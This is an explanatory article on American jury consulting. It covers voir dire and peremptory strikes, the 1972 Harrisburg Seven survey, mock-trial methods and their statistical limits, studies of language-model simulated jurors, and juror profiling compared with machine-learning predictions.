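# Jury consulting and the legal tolerance of optimized courtroom persuasion

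## How American juries are chosen and where consultants come in

Jury consulting, or trial consulting, is the business of helping lawyers persuade juries. A trial consultant, often a psychologist, advises lawyers on which prospective jurors to remove, how to prepare witnesses and how to present the case. The consultant may also test the case beforehand on ordinary people paid to act as jurors. The trade began in the United States in the early 1970s and remains largely American, because lawyers in most other countries have little chance to question or remove jurors.

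American courts allow nearly all of what jury consultants do, while judges tell every jury to decide only on the evidence and the law. The two practices have coexisted for fifty years. This now interests people with no stake in any trial, because an AI system can adapt an argument to the particular person, panel or model that will judge it, which is roughly what consultants have been helping lawyers do by hand.

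### From summons to sworn jury

To find jurors, officials gather residents' names from voter rolls, driver records, tax filings or similar sources, draw some at random and mail a summons to each person drawn. The people summoned make up the venire. When a judge needs a jury, court staff randomly draw a smaller panel from the venire and send it to the courtroom.

The makeup of a jury pool depends partly on which records it is drawn from. By the 1970s researchers on voting had established that black people, women, the young, the old and people with less money or schooling registered and voted at lower rates than others, so a pool drawn from voter rolls alone had too few of them. Lawyers may contest a list on that ground. In *Scientific Jury Selection*, a review of the field, Cleary quotes a 1968 federal statute that promises criminal defendants a jury selected "at random from a fair cross-section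 of the community." In practice the promise covers the pool and does not guarantee that the seated jurors will mirror the community. Chance plays a much smaller part once the panel enters the courtroom.

The judge, the lawyers or both question the panel of prospective jurors, a stage called voir dire. The official purpose is to find bias. A juror may know a witness, have read about the case, or hold a view that would make a fair hearing impossible. Jurors can be removed in two ways. In a challenge for cause, a lawyer gives a reason, the other side may answer, and the judge decides. Each side may make as many of these challenges as it can justify. A peremptory challenge, or strike, needs no stated reason, though the Constitution forbids strikes based on race or sex. Each side has a fixed number of strikes. Each state sets its own number, but the federal figures are typical enough to serve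 as a guide.

| Federal trial | Strikes for prosecution or plaintiff | Strikes for defense |
|---|---|---|
| Capital case | 20 | 20 |
| Other felony | 6 | 10 |
| Misdemeanor | 3 | 3 |
| Civil case | 3 | 3 |

In an ordinary federal felony trial, if both sides use every peremptory strike, the judge needs 28 people who have survived challenges for cause to seat a jury of twelve, not counting alternates. The lawyers may dismiss more than half of those 28 because they do not want them on the jury.

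Lawyers in this system can only remove jurors, not pick them, and the other side is likely to strike anyone who looks ideal. The practical skill is therefore spotting the worst prospects. The *2026 Voir Dire College Materials* (2026), from a training course on questioning jurors, include a session on the value of "deselection". They also advise lawyers who want a removal for cause to rely on the juror's own words. If a juror admits to a bias in open court, the judge can dismiss them without the lawyer having to use a strike.

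Those who remain take an oath. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that every sitting juror in the case against Enrique Tarrio and other members of the Proud Boys over the 2021 attack on the US Capitol had sworn to put aside anything read or heard earlier and decide solely on the evidence and the law. Yet 13 of the 16 people seated had heard of the group, and at least five thought its views "far-right," "extremist" or "radical." The court allowed people who knew of the group to serve if they promised to set that knowledge aside, and it used voir dire to judge whether each person could keep the promise.

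The judge instructs the jurors on the law. They are supposed to find the facts from the testimony and exhibits, apply that law, and disregard everything else. Jury consulting is based on doubt that they do this. Jay Schulman, the sociologist who did most to start the trade, believed, according to Cleary, that who sits on a jury influences the outcome at least as much as the evidence and the lawyers' arguments do.

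### The Harrisburg Seven

Schulman got to act on that belief in a political trial. Early in 1972 the federal government tried Philip Berrigan, a Catholic priest already in prison for destroying draft records, Elizabeth McAlister, a nun, and five other opponents of the Vietnam War. Prosecutors alleged that they had conspired to kidnap Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, blow up heating tunnels in Washington and vandalize draft boards. The case was brought in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, a conservative city, and the defendants' friends suspected that the prosecutors had chosen it for that reason.

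Schulman, then at Columbia University, joined the defense with the social psychologist Richard Christie, Philip Shaver and several others. They worked unpaid because they sympathized with the cause. Pretrial polling suggested that eight in ten registered voters in the area held views unfavorable to the defense, so the group did not expect a friendly jury and said it wanted only a fair one.

In the Scottsboro case of the 1930s, Elmo Roper, one of the first professional pollsters, had already surveyed local people to support a request to move the trial. The Harrisburg team instead used a survey to decide which prospective jurors to strike. They could not poll the panel itself, but they could ask other local residents about the war, the government and the defendants, record each person's background, and work out which backgrounds went with which opinions. In court, the lawyers could then use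 a prospective juror's background as a clue to opinions the juror might not volunteer. People in the field came to call this scientific jury selection.

According to Cleary, the team surveyed more than 1,000 Harrisburg residents and then conducted follow-up interviews. Women and Democrats seemed better for the defense, while religious people, college graduates and subscribers to *Reader's Digest* seemed better for the prosecution. A lawyer relying on instinct would probably have guessed wrong about the graduates, because so much of the antiwar movement was on campuses. That finding held for Harrisburg in 1972, and the method gives no reason to assume it would hold elsewhere.

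Choosing the jury took about four weeks. TIME's *To Pick a Jury of Twelve* sampled prospective jurors' answers to questions about war in general and Vietnam in particular. One man described himself as open-minded and added that he had belonged to the Patriotic Order of the Sons of America for 44 years. His answer is typical of what lawyers have to work with. Someone has to decide whether to believe a prospective juror who claims to be neutral when his background may suggest otherwise.

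The jury of nine women and three men deadlocked on the main conspiracy charge, according to a wire report in the Journal and Courier (1972), an Indiana newspaper, the day after the trial closed. One juror put the vote at 10 to 2 for acquittal. Some later accounts wrongly report that the jury acquitted all seven defendants of the serious charges. The jury did convict Berrigan, a priest, and McAlister, a nun, of smuggling letters in and out of the prison. The trial judge, Herman (1972), in *United States v. Ahmad*, upheld four such convictions against Berrigan and three against McAlister, but an appeals court later threw out most of them. The other five defendants went free.

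Four-fifths of local voters had leaned against the defense, yet ten of the twelve jurors sided with it on the most important charge. The contrast brought the method notoriety, but it is weak evidence that the method worked, because a jury chosen by lot might also have refused to convict. The government's case depended almost entirely on the smuggled letters and on an informer, Boyd Douglas, whom The New York Review of Books described as a convict with "an extraordinary record of lying, violence, and evasion." TIME counted 64 witnesses and thought the central question of when loose talk becomes conspiracy was still unanswered. The juror profile was also far from perfect, since one of the two jurors who held out for conviction was a woman.

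The research may also have influenced the defense's surprise decision to rest without calling a single witness. Ramsey Clark, the former US attorney general who led the defense, reasoned that the jurors already sympathized with his Catholic clients and that hearing them testify about burning draft cards would spoil that sympathy. Consultants would later make much of their living by judging how to present a case to a particular jury.

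### From volunteers to firms

For several years the work stayed in political cases. The government prosecuted Russell Means and Dennis Banks, leaders of the American Indian Movement, over the 1973 occupation of Wounded Knee. Schulman and Christie explained in a radio interview, MPR's *Jay Schulman and Richard Christie on Wounded Knee trial jury selection* (1974), that a defense survey found widespread prejudice against Native Americans in South Dakota, and the trial moved to St. Paul, Minnesota. John McConahay, a psychologist at Duke University, led a team that did similar work for Joan Little, a black woman on trial in North Carolina. The team's surveys helped move the trial out of a county with unusually strong racial hostility. The defense, which also consulted an astrologer, then used the team's profile of the ideal juror to guide its strikes. The jury acquitted Little after barely an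 hour.

Some of these volunteers continued this work for decades. In The Jury Expert (2014), the journal of the American Society of Trial Consultants, one practitioner recalls unpaid work on many political trials, starting in 1973 with the trial of the Camden , 28 antiwar activists accused of breaking into draft offices. But the method was used across the political spectrum. Cleary's list of 1970s cases includes those of Angela Davis, the Attica prison uprising and John Mitchell, Nixon's attorney general.

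Civil suits offered consultants the most money. In 1980 the telephone company MCI used scientific jury selection in its antitrust case against AT&T, and the jury awarded it $600 million, a sum that surprised observers. Nobody can say how much the consultants contributed to the award, but corporations facing claims that large had reason to pay for even a small advantage. During the 1980s, what had been part-time work for sympathetic professors became an industry. Firms borrowed focus groups and consumer profiling from market research, and added practice trials, witness preparation and the design of courtroom exhibits. Most of the work moved out of the universities and lost what Cleary calls its political charge.

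Cleary cites figures from 1999 that put jury consulting at about $400 million a year, with over 400 firms and over 700 practitioners. The figures are old, but they show how large the trade grew within three decades. Its practitioners include psychologists, sociologists, lawyers and people from communications and marketing. In high-stakes civil suits both sides usually hire a consultant, and many lawyers consider this standard practice. Consultants still work on criminal cases, but mostly those that draw heavy press coverage. The best known is the 1995 murder trial of the former football player O. J. Simpson, in which Jo-Ellan Dimitrius advised the defense and the prosecution dismissed its own consultant early on.

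Choosing jurors has become a smaller part of the job, which is why many practitioners prefer "trial consultant" to "jury consultant." Some now say "litigation consultant," because so many disputes end in a settlement or before an arbitrator. A consultant can be worth the fee even when a case never reaches a jury. Lawyers decide whether to settle, and for how much, partly by guessing what a jury would do, and a consultant can help them guess better.

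Consultants vary in how scientific their methods are. The most scientific use random samples and multiple regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several traits at once. Dimitrius's approach is much less formal. She has written that reading people is "neither a science nor an innate gift" and describes watching for patterns in appearance, voice and body language. She has also said she sometimes goes by gut feeling. Clients may have trouble telling these approaches apart, since consultants tend to guard their methods as trade secrets, even from one another.

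Unlike lawyers, who must be admitted to the bar, trial consultants need no official credential. Cleary, writing in the 2000s, called the field "virtually unregulated" and noted its lack of clear professional standards. No state appears to have introduced a license since. Consultants can join the American Society of Trial Consultants, a professional association, but they don't have to be members to practice.

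Consultants mainly use four techniques with real or simulated jurors. A mock jury is a group of paid stand-ins who hear a version of the case before trial and give a verdict, so that the lawyers can find and change arguments that fail. Juror profiling is the attempt to predict a named person's leaning from personal data, answers or online activity, and it developed directly from the Harrisburg survey. In psychologically informed voir dire, lawyers word and order their questions to draw out bias, and sometimes to introduce the themes of their case before any witness testifies. A shadow jury is a group of paid stand-ins who follow the real trial, often from the public seats, and report their reactions to one side throughout.

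## Mock juries: testing a case before trial

The mock jury usually comes first among these techniques, because lawyers use it while they can still rewrite their arguments or settle the case.

### A mock trial, step by step

The consultant first recruits mock jurors, often through a market research firm. They are usually chosen to resemble the venire in age, sex, race, schooling and work, and screening questions remove anyone who knows the parties or the dispute. *Mirroring Reality*, a guide from EmCee Research, a firm that recruits mock jurors, recommends matching the juries that courts actually seat. In the guide's example city, 50 to 60 percent of seated jurors have a college education, so the mock jury should have the same share, even if the census figure differs. The firm is advertising its own service, but its reasoning is sound, because hardship excuses, challenges for cause and strikes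 all change the group between the summons and the oath.

A mock jury exercise normally takes one day, sometimes two. According to Quirk's, a trade magazine for market researchers, 30 or more people may sit together for most of that time while lawyers present the case. Lawyers from the client's law firm commonly play both sides. They condense weeks of trial into a few hours of argument, key documents and clips of recorded testimony. The lawyer who plays the opponent has to argue well, because a weak performance would make the client's case look stronger than it is.

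After each part, the mock jurors fill in a private questionnaire about which side they favor, how sure they are and what they did not understand. Because they answer several times, the consultant can see when their opinions changed. If a panel favors the plaintiff after the opening arguments but turns away after seeing one email, the plaintiff's lawyers know they must explain that email.

The audience then splits into juries of 8 to 12, each in its own room, with a verdict form and a short version of the judge's instructions. A moderator for each jury watches from behind a one-way mirror and interviews the jurors at the end of the day. Deliberation reveals things that questionnaires miss. Jurors may replace a lawyer's favorite phrase with one of their own, or an argument that seemed strong beforehand may lose support once a single person attacks it.

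Afterwards the lawyers revise their case. They may build it around a theme the jurors came up with, move a confusing witness to later in the trial, or ask for less money if the first figure offended the jurors. In the biggest cases they then test the new version. Lat reports in *Why Jury Consultants Are Now Essential In High-Stakes Trials* that consultants may run several mock trials over weeks or months, using the first to find themes and the next to refine them.

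Lawyers also use focus groups, in which a moderator leads a handful of people through a discussion of the facts or a possible theme, often with no verdict at the end. Focus groups suit the early months, when the lawyers are still deciding what the case is about. Mock juries come later, once the lawyers have a settled theory of the case to test, according to *How Market Research Firms Support Mock Jury Research and Legal Strategy*, a guide from Nelson Recruiting.

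The other method is the large online sample, in which hundreds of people read a summary or watch a video at home and answer questions, usually without deliberating. *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements* (Rabb, 2026), an article for the insurance trade, reports that some plaintiffs' firms now hire online mock juries of as many as 1,200 people. The insurers and defense lawyers Rabb interviewed blame such methods for rising awards. Both groups have a stake in lower awards, and nobody has isolated the effect of mock jury research on them.

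A large sample also lets the consultant run a proper experiment, giving randomly chosen halves different versions of the case and comparing their verdicts. This is safer than asking people what swayed them, because they are poor judges of that. Chao, Robertson and Yokum describe a study in which about 1,000 mock jurors decided the same malpractice case, half of them after reading an article highly prejudicial to the doctor. Nine in ten said the article would not affect their verdict. Chao and colleagues cite this as a warning against asking a focus group what mattered to it.

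### How much a small panel can tell

Suppose 36 mock jurors split evenly between the two sides. If they were a random sample of the people who might serve, the 95 percent margin of error would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share favoring one side and n is the number of mock jurors. With p at 0.5 and n at 36, the margin is about 16 percentage points either way. True support for the plaintiff could be anywhere from about 34 to 66 percent, so the case could be weak or strong.

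| Mock jurors | 95 percent margin when opinion splits evenly |
|---|---|
| 12 | ± 28 points |
| 36 | ± 16 points |
| 100 | ± 10 points |
| 400 | ± 5 points |
| 1,200 | ± 3 points |

Comparing two versions of a case takes even more people. If 18 jurors hear one version and 18 hear another, the margin of error on the difference is about 33 points, which would hide almost any realistic improvement. With 600 in each group, it falls below 6 points.

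These figures apply to opinions that people form separately. Mock jurors influence one another when they deliberate, so three juries of twelve give something closer to three results than to 36. If real juries would find for the plaintiff 60 percent of the time, and mock juries behaved exactly like real ones, at least two out of three mock juries would still find for the defendant about 35 percent of the time. A 2–1 result is therefore a poor forecast of the verdict.

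Small panels are much better at finding problems than at predicting verdicts. If one person in ten would misread a key document, the chance that at least one of 36 mock jurors misreads it is about 98 percent. The lawyers can then relabel the document without knowing exactly how common the mistake is. A consultant can therefore honestly recommend a mock trial for improving a case while warning the client not to trust its verdict.

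A bigger sample doesn't correct every error. Mock jurors volunteer for the fee rather than answering a summons as real jurors do. An online panel of 1,200 can measure very precisely how people react to a 20-minute summary, but twelve people may react differently to a three-week trial.

### Whether mock verdicts match real ones

No study seems to have applied one method of running mock trials to many cases and systematically compared the results with the real verdicts. Clients keep their results private, and many cases settle before a verdict. Even with the data, the comparison would be hard to interpret. If a mock trial exposes a weakness and the lawyers fix it, the real jury ought to decide differently, so a wrong forecast can be a sign that the exercise worked.

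Academic researchers rely on simulations because they cannot assign real juries to experimental conditions or watch them decide, as Bornstein and McCabe point out in *Jurors of the Absurd?* (2005). In *Mock juries, real trials* (2024), Ross adds that some of the best-known recent research programs on juries have reached opposite conclusions.

Bornstein (1999), in *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, found 26 studies that compared student mock jurors with other adults. The two groups reached different verdicts overall in only five. Where they differed, students tended to be more lenient toward criminal defendants and more generous to people suing for money. Another 11 studies varied how mock jurors received the case, for example on video or in writing. The format changed verdicts in three, but not in a consistent direction.

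Those results reassured psychologists, who depend heavily on students. Of the 113 jury simulations that the journal *Law and Human Behavior* published in its first 20 years, nearly two-thirds used student jurors and more than half presented the trial in writing. But students and other mock jurors can agree with each other and still differ from real jurors. The two groups also do not always agree. When McCabe and colleagues ran a mock hearing on whether to confine a sexually violent offender, 240 representative adults were more punitive than 138 students and gave more weight to the clinical expert.

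The most obvious difference between a mock jury and a real one is that a mock verdict has no consequences. *Guilty or Not Guilty* describes three experiments in which some participants believed their decision would have real consequences. In all three, those participants convicted more often. One experiment also varied how attractive the defendant's character seemed, and this influenced judgments of guilt only among people who knew the case was hypothetical. Other experiments of the same type have found that real stakes made people more lenient or made no difference, so a consultant can't correct for the lack of consequences by adjusting mock results by a fixed amount.

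Jury consultants disagree about how far to trust mock trial results. *Much More than a Hunch* (2021), published by Courtroom Sciences, a company that sells mock trials, argues that well-designed ones can predict both liability and damages far better than a lawyer's hunch. *Trust Your Mock Trial to a Point*, a more cautious consultant's article on JD Supra, argues that the panel, the evidence and the time available differ too much from those in a real trial for the results to be a reliable forecast. The second view fits the arithmetic better, at least for panels of the usual size.

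Hunches set a low standard, however. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty et al., 2010) surveyed lawyers in 44 states who had a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum outcome that would count as a win and estimated the probability of doing at least that well. The researchers called back afterwards and got results for 481 cases. The lawyers' average confidence was 64 percent, but 56 percent of them reached their goal.

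The average error was eight points, but errors were larger at both ends of the range. Lawyers who put their chances at 45 percent or lower gave an average estimate of 27 percent and succeeded 48 percent of the time. Civil lawyers who put theirs above 75 percent gave an average estimate of 81 percent and succeeded 63 percent of the time. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as newer ones.

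Only 31 percent of these cases went to trial, and most of the others settled, so the study measured forecasts of how cases end rather than of jury verdicts. It did not test mock juries, but it shows why an overconfident lawyer might gain from watching strangers reject a favorite argument, even if the strangers' vote is a poor forecast.

### Jurors simulated by language models

Several companies now sell mock juries simulated by large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give the model a description of a person and a summary of the case, then ask for that person's verdict. They can repeat this for as many invented people as the client wants, but this solves the problem of sample size only if the model answers as real people fitting those descriptions would.

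Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, tested whether language models could predict the judgments of about 1,200 American adults eligible for jury service. Each person read one of four versions of a robbery case, which differed in how directly a co-defendant's confession implicated the accused, and rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made a guilty verdict. The researchers gave three models the same cases, along with each participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked them to predict that person's rating.

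| Method of prediction | Average miss, in points | Average tilt, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Always naming the human average | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the models, because always guessing the average human rating, regardless of personal details, would have been more accurate than any of them. GPT-4.1 got the average right, but Claude rated the confession as much weaker evidence than people did. A defense lawyer who relied on Claude would have greatly underestimated how much the confession would hurt the client.

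The paper's title comes from an earlier stage, when the researchers let the models invent their own jurors. One was a 102-year-old marine biologist and DJ, and another was the manager from the television comedy *The Office*. The researchers later trained a small open model on the answers they had collected from people, and they report that its answers came much closer to human ones. They did not set aside any of the human answers for testing, so some of the improvement may be memorization.

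An earlier comparison found the models too uniform. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) reused the trial transcript from a published experiment on human mock jurors. The transcript covered a sexual assault trial in eight pages and came in 24 versions, on which they collected 2,304 verdicts from GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models convicted 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the humans. Yet the models gave a higher average probability of guilt, about 64 percent against 59, so their threshold for conviction was apparently higher.

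The models did respond to some details in the same direction as people. Both were harsher when there were five accusers instead of one, and when the defendant was white rather than black. But the models' ratings varied much less, with standard deviations of about 3 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 22 to 32 for people. This is a serious fault for a trial lawyer, because a panel of near-identical jurors gives little idea of whom to strike.

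Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these two studies. The largest test of newer models is JuryBench, built from 500 invented criminal cases for *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (Wu, 2026). GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practicing lawyer checked them. Each case had two possible defendants, one who fitted a stereotype and one who went against it, and twelve jurors ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each of 20 models played every juror, with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant pleaded for sympathy, offered a justification or expressed remorse. This produced more than 400,000 verdicts, which Wu scored by the severity of the crime.

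For most models, the statement left between 70 and 80 percent of verdicts unchanged. Wu compares this with the familiar claim that about 80 percent of jurors make up their minds after the opening statements, and concludes that simulated jurors also stick to their early impressions. The claim about human jurors is disputed, and the comparison is loose. The simulated jurors had all the evidence with or without the statement, and those given the statement read it together with everything else, so they had no earlier impression to keep. A more modest reading is that a short plea seldom outweighs the evidence.

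When the statement changed a verdict, it more often hurt the defendant. Average severity rose in 15 of the 20 models, sometimes because the simulated juror took remorse as an admission. But with Gemini 3 Flash, the statement softened 15 percent of verdicts and hardened 5 percent, while with Qwen3 it softened 11 percent and hardened 19 percent. A defense lawyer deciding whether the client should speak would get opposite advice depending on which of these two models the vendor had chosen. With GPT-5.5, the statement softened about 9 percent of verdicts and hardened about the same share, which random variation between runs might also produce.

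The strongest influence was what Wu calls background fit. Simulated jurors were more lenient after a statement from a defendant whose background suited their own politics. Human jurors may well do the same, but JuryBench can't confirm it. Wu's human check used 12 participants and 25 cases. The participants' verdicts followed a similar overall pattern, with 70 percent unchanged, 13 percent softer and 17 percent harsher. But nearly all the participants were political moderates, and they tended to overlook the defendant's background, so Wu left that factor out of the human analysis. The models learned from human writing, so they could be reproducing a stereotype of how partisans judge.

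JuryBench also leaves out deliberation, the part of a mock trial that lawyers most want to watch. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to simulate it in which models re-enacted the film *12 Angry Men*, where one juror gradually wins over eleven others. The models could play the dissenter convincingly, but the other jurors rarely changed their minds, and the most common result was a hung jury. The model that behaved most like the film's jurors, Llama 4 Scout, was not the one that ranks highest on standard tests, so a more capable model may not make a more realistic juror. Chatbots can also agree readily. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a public demonstration in October 2025 in which three chatbots discussed a robbery case and unanimously acquitted a teenager whom the judge in the real case had found guilty.

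The evidence on commercial AI jurors is thin and mixed. *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case*, a post on the law firm Holland & Hart's blog, quotes a 2025 analysis by Schweitzer and Salerno, who tried such products on two cases. The predictions differed widely from human decisions, from one another, and from one run to the next.

On the other side, *The Future of Litigation Research* (Reeves and Yeykelis, 2026) describes a live contest in Nashville between a human mock jury and a simulated one. Yeykelis runs Viewpoints.ai, which supplied the simulation and advertises that both juries produced a seven-vote majority for the defense. A match in one case proves little, and the human jury was itself a mock jury with all the weaknesses described above.

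For now, a simulated panel is best used as a cheap first test of a case. It can produce objections that a lawyer has not thought of, which are useful even if the panel is wrong about how common they would be among real jurors. The studies so far give no good reason to trust its estimates of the odds of winning or the likely size of an award.

### What the law requires

Lawyers can hold a mock trial, with people or software, without getting a court's permission or telling the judge or the other side. The law treats it as private preparation, much like hiring an investigator.

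The relevant rules concern contact with real jurors. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.5, which most states follow in some form, forbids lawyers to influence prospective jurors by unlawful means or to communicate privately with them during the case without legal authority. The rule does not mention mock trials, but a mock juror later summoned for the same case would already have heard, in private, a version of it that one side had prepared.

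Recruiters therefore turn away anyone with a pending summons. In a small county, or when the trial is soon, they may recruit in a similar county nearby. If a mock juror is still called for the real trial, the voir dire questions about prior knowledge of the case should reveal that they took part, and the judge would very likely excuse them. The risk grows with the size of the sample, so a firm that wants hundreds of local people online has to screen especially carefully.

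Before they hear anything about the case, mock jurors normally sign an agreement not to discuss it, post about it or take materials home. Consultants often don't reveal which side is paying, partly for secrecy and partly so that jurors don't try to please the client. Because the agreement is an ordinary contract, the client could sue a mock juror who broke it, but would recover little from someone who earned a day's fee, and the information would already have been disclosed. The agreement binds only the people who signed it and cannot override a court order to testify. Lawyers rely mainly on the separate rules that protect work product to keep the results from the opponent.

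## Juror profiling: predicting how a person will vote

A mock jury gives lawyers an idea of how people in general react to a case. Once a panel enters the courtroom, lawyers also need to guess how particular people will vote. They do this through juror profiling, which still uses much the same method that Schulman's team used in Harrisburg. The main additions since then are records of people's online activity and software that can collect and score them.

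### From a survey to a score

To profile jurors, a consultant starts by surveying several hundred local residents, or an online sample chosen to resemble them. The consultant describes the dispute and asks respondents which side they favor. They also answer questions about their backgrounds, relevant experiences (such as having sued someone or lost a job unfairly) and opinions on the subject of the case. A large online mock jury can serve as this survey, because its members also answer questions and give verdicts.

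The consultant then works out which answers go with which verdict. A common tool is logistic regression, which turns a person's answers into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

In this formula, p is the probability that the person favors the plaintiff, each x is an answer coded as a number, and each b is a weight calculated from the survey. In an invented example about a firing, the starting value b₀ is 0.3, believing that people sue mainly for money has a weight of −1.0, and having once lost a job unfairly has a weight of +0.8. A prospective juror who holds the belief and never lost a job unfairly gets a total of −0.7, which means a 33 percent chance of favoring the plaintiff. One who rejects the belief and did lose a job unfairly gets a total of 1.1, which means a 75 percent chance.

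To use these weights, the consultant must know how the people on the panel would answer. Voir dire is often too short to find out, so in larger cases lawyers ask the judge for a written questionnaire. William Orrick, a federal judge in San Francisco, has the court's jury office collect answers and gives them to both sides before trial, along with the jurors' names. But Daniel Wolfe of the consulting firm Magna says in the ABA Journal's *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors* (2023) that in most cases his side doesn't get a list of jurors until the day of the trial.

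A consultant who has a prospective juror's name can search public records for clues to how that person might vote. *When Jury Duty Means Surrendering Your Digital Life* (Faulkner, 2025) lists what these records may contain: party registration, home value, lawsuits, political donations, divorces and evictions. Federal law bars lawyers from pulling a credit report to choose a jury, but public bankruptcies and liens reveal much of the same information.

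Several companies sell software that does this research in minutes. According to Faulkner, Magna's JuryScout gathers years of posts and comments, Vijilent's Reveal searches a person's wording for hidden bias, and Momus Analytics ranks jurors partly by how much they are likely to sway the others. Ferretly advertises scans of up to ten years of public activity on platforms including Facebook and Pinterest. These are largely the sellers' own descriptions, and none of the four appears to have published a test of its scores against real verdicts.

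A survey can link the answer to a question with a verdict, but software that analyzes a person's old posts must first infer what they would have answered. Job titles are also indirect evidence. A consultant quoted in the ABA Journal's article points out that a manager's position gives some hint of leadership but reveals little about personality, which matters more in a jury room.

The lawyers end up with a ranking of the panel from best to worst for their side. They adjust it based on what they see and hear during voir dire, then use their strikes on the lowest-ranked people.

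### Backgrounds and beliefs

Demographic traits are the easiest facts to learn about a juror, but they are usually the least useful for predicting a vote. In a short review, Oostinga and Willmott (2017) cite an estimate that demographic factors alone "accurately predict as little as 2% of trial verdicts." The figure makes sense as a share of variance, the usual measure in this research of how much of the difference between jurors a trait accounts for. It can't be the share of verdicts predicted correctly, because a coin toss would predict half of them.

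Suppose half the people in a group have a certain trait, and the group splits evenly on the verdict. If the trait explains 2 percent of the variance in verdicts, about 57 percent of people with the trait favor one side, compared with 43 percent of those without it. A lawyer who guessed from the trait alone would be right about 57 percent of the time instead of 50.

A juror's background affects the verdict mostly through the juror's beliefs, and each step weakens the connection. In a made-up example, income has a correlation of 0.3 with distrust of lawsuits, and that distrust has a correlation of 0.5 with the verdict. If income has no other influence, its correlation with the verdict is only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Squaring the correlations shows that income explains about 2 percent of the variance in verdicts, while distrust explains 25 percent. Asking about the belief directly can therefore be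 much more informative than asking about income.

Jurors' backgrounds have some effect on how they lean. In *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition*, Lehmann and Smith compared the leanings of jurors who had heard the same criminal case, before they deliberated. Jurors with more income, education or religious commitment leaned toward the prosecution, and the pattern was most consistent for income. Black jurors leaned toward the defense, especially when the defendant was also black. Women leaned weakly toward the prosecution on some questions, depending partly on the victim's sex. The Harrisburg survey had found similar patterns for education and religion but the opposite for women.

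Broad personality traits and general attitudes do not predict verdicts much better. Ellsworth, in *Some steps between attitudes and verdicts*, notes that most attempts to use them have explained only a small share of the variance in verdicts. Ellsworth disagrees with some commentators' conclusion that verdicts depend almost entirely on the evidence and hardly at all on who the jurors are, because jurors who have heard identical evidence usually disagree on their first ballot. These jurors must therefore differ in some way that the usual personality tests fail to measure well.

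Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies of juries that deliberated, about two-thirds of them mock juries. The factors with consistent effects on jury results included the mix of attitudes on the jury, the mix of authoritarian personalities, and the strength of the evidence.

Consultants make a similar distinction when they advise on jurors' politics, which many lawyers now use as a shortcut for predicting votes. Courtroom Sciences' *Predicting Jurors Verdict Leanings in the Trump Era* (2025) warns that lawyers who give too much weight to party could lose the case. The firm advises against relying on any one or two indicators, except when a juror has an experience or belief closely tied to the dispute. This advice suits the firm's business, since it sells fuller profiles, but it is also consistent with the research.

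### Three consultants against two algorithms

Few researchers have tested whether professional consultants can predict how jurors will vote. Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues did so in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026), with 410 mock jurors recruited online. Each completed a questionnaire about their background, experiences and opinions, read a summary of a wrongful-termination case, and chose the plaintiff, the defense or neither. The researchers excluded people who chose neither, and 410 is presumably the number who remained, since the groups they analyzed add up to that total.

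Three professional consultants read the case and the questionnaires and classified each juror as leaning toward the plaintiff or the defense. They worked separately and did not see the verdicts. The researchers used the consultants' majority view as the human prediction.

The researchers compared the consultants with two standard algorithms. A random forest builds many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions, and predicts the verdict that most of the trees produce. The k-nearest-neighbors method finds the earlier jurors whose answers most resemble the new juror's and predicts the verdict most of them gave. The researchers developed both algorithms using the verdicts of 273 jurors, then tested the algorithms and the consultants on the other 137.

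The consultants were right 69.3 percent of the time and the random forest 81.8 percent. Someone who ignored the questionnaires and always predicted the majority side, evidently the plaintiff, would have been right 56.9 percent of the time. That baseline can be worked out from the published figures for recall, the share of one side's jurors that a method correctly identifies. Recall was 0.756 for the consultants, 0.859 for the forest and 0.885 for nearest neighbors. With 137 test jurors in total, those values fit 59, 67 and 69 correct out of 78, so 78 jurors favored one side and 59 the other.

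| Method | Plaintiff jurors identified (of 78) | Defense jurors identified (of 59) | All correct (of 137) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always saying "plaintiff" | 78 | 0 | 78 (56.9%) |
| Consultants' majority | 59 | 36 | 95 (69.3%) |
| k-nearest neighbors | 69 | 40 | 109 (79.6%) |
| Random forest | 67 | 45 | 112 (81.8%) |

The consultants got 17 more jurors right than a guesser with no information about individuals, and the forest got 34 more. The consultants' advantage over the guesser is probably real, since by a standard test, luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 percent of the time. The forest's advantage over the consultants is clearer, because it was right about 21 jurors whom they got wrong and wrong about only 4 whom they got right.

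A plaintiff's lawyer wants to avoid striking jurors who favor the plaintiff. Of the 55 people the consultants marked as leaning toward the defense, 19 (35 percent) in fact favored the plaintiff. The random forest marked 56 people as leaning toward the defense, and 11 of them (20 percent) favored the plaintiff. If the lawyer had struck people at random, 57 percent of the strikes would have removed jurors who favored the plaintiff.

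The consultants' predictions also matched one another far more closely than they matched the jurors' verdicts. Murthy and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 among the consultants. The same formula gives about 0.37 for agreement between their majority view and the actual verdicts. The consultants seem to have shared beliefs about which people favor plaintiffs, and some of those beliefs were wrong. A client would therefore have gained little by hiring a second consultant to check the first.

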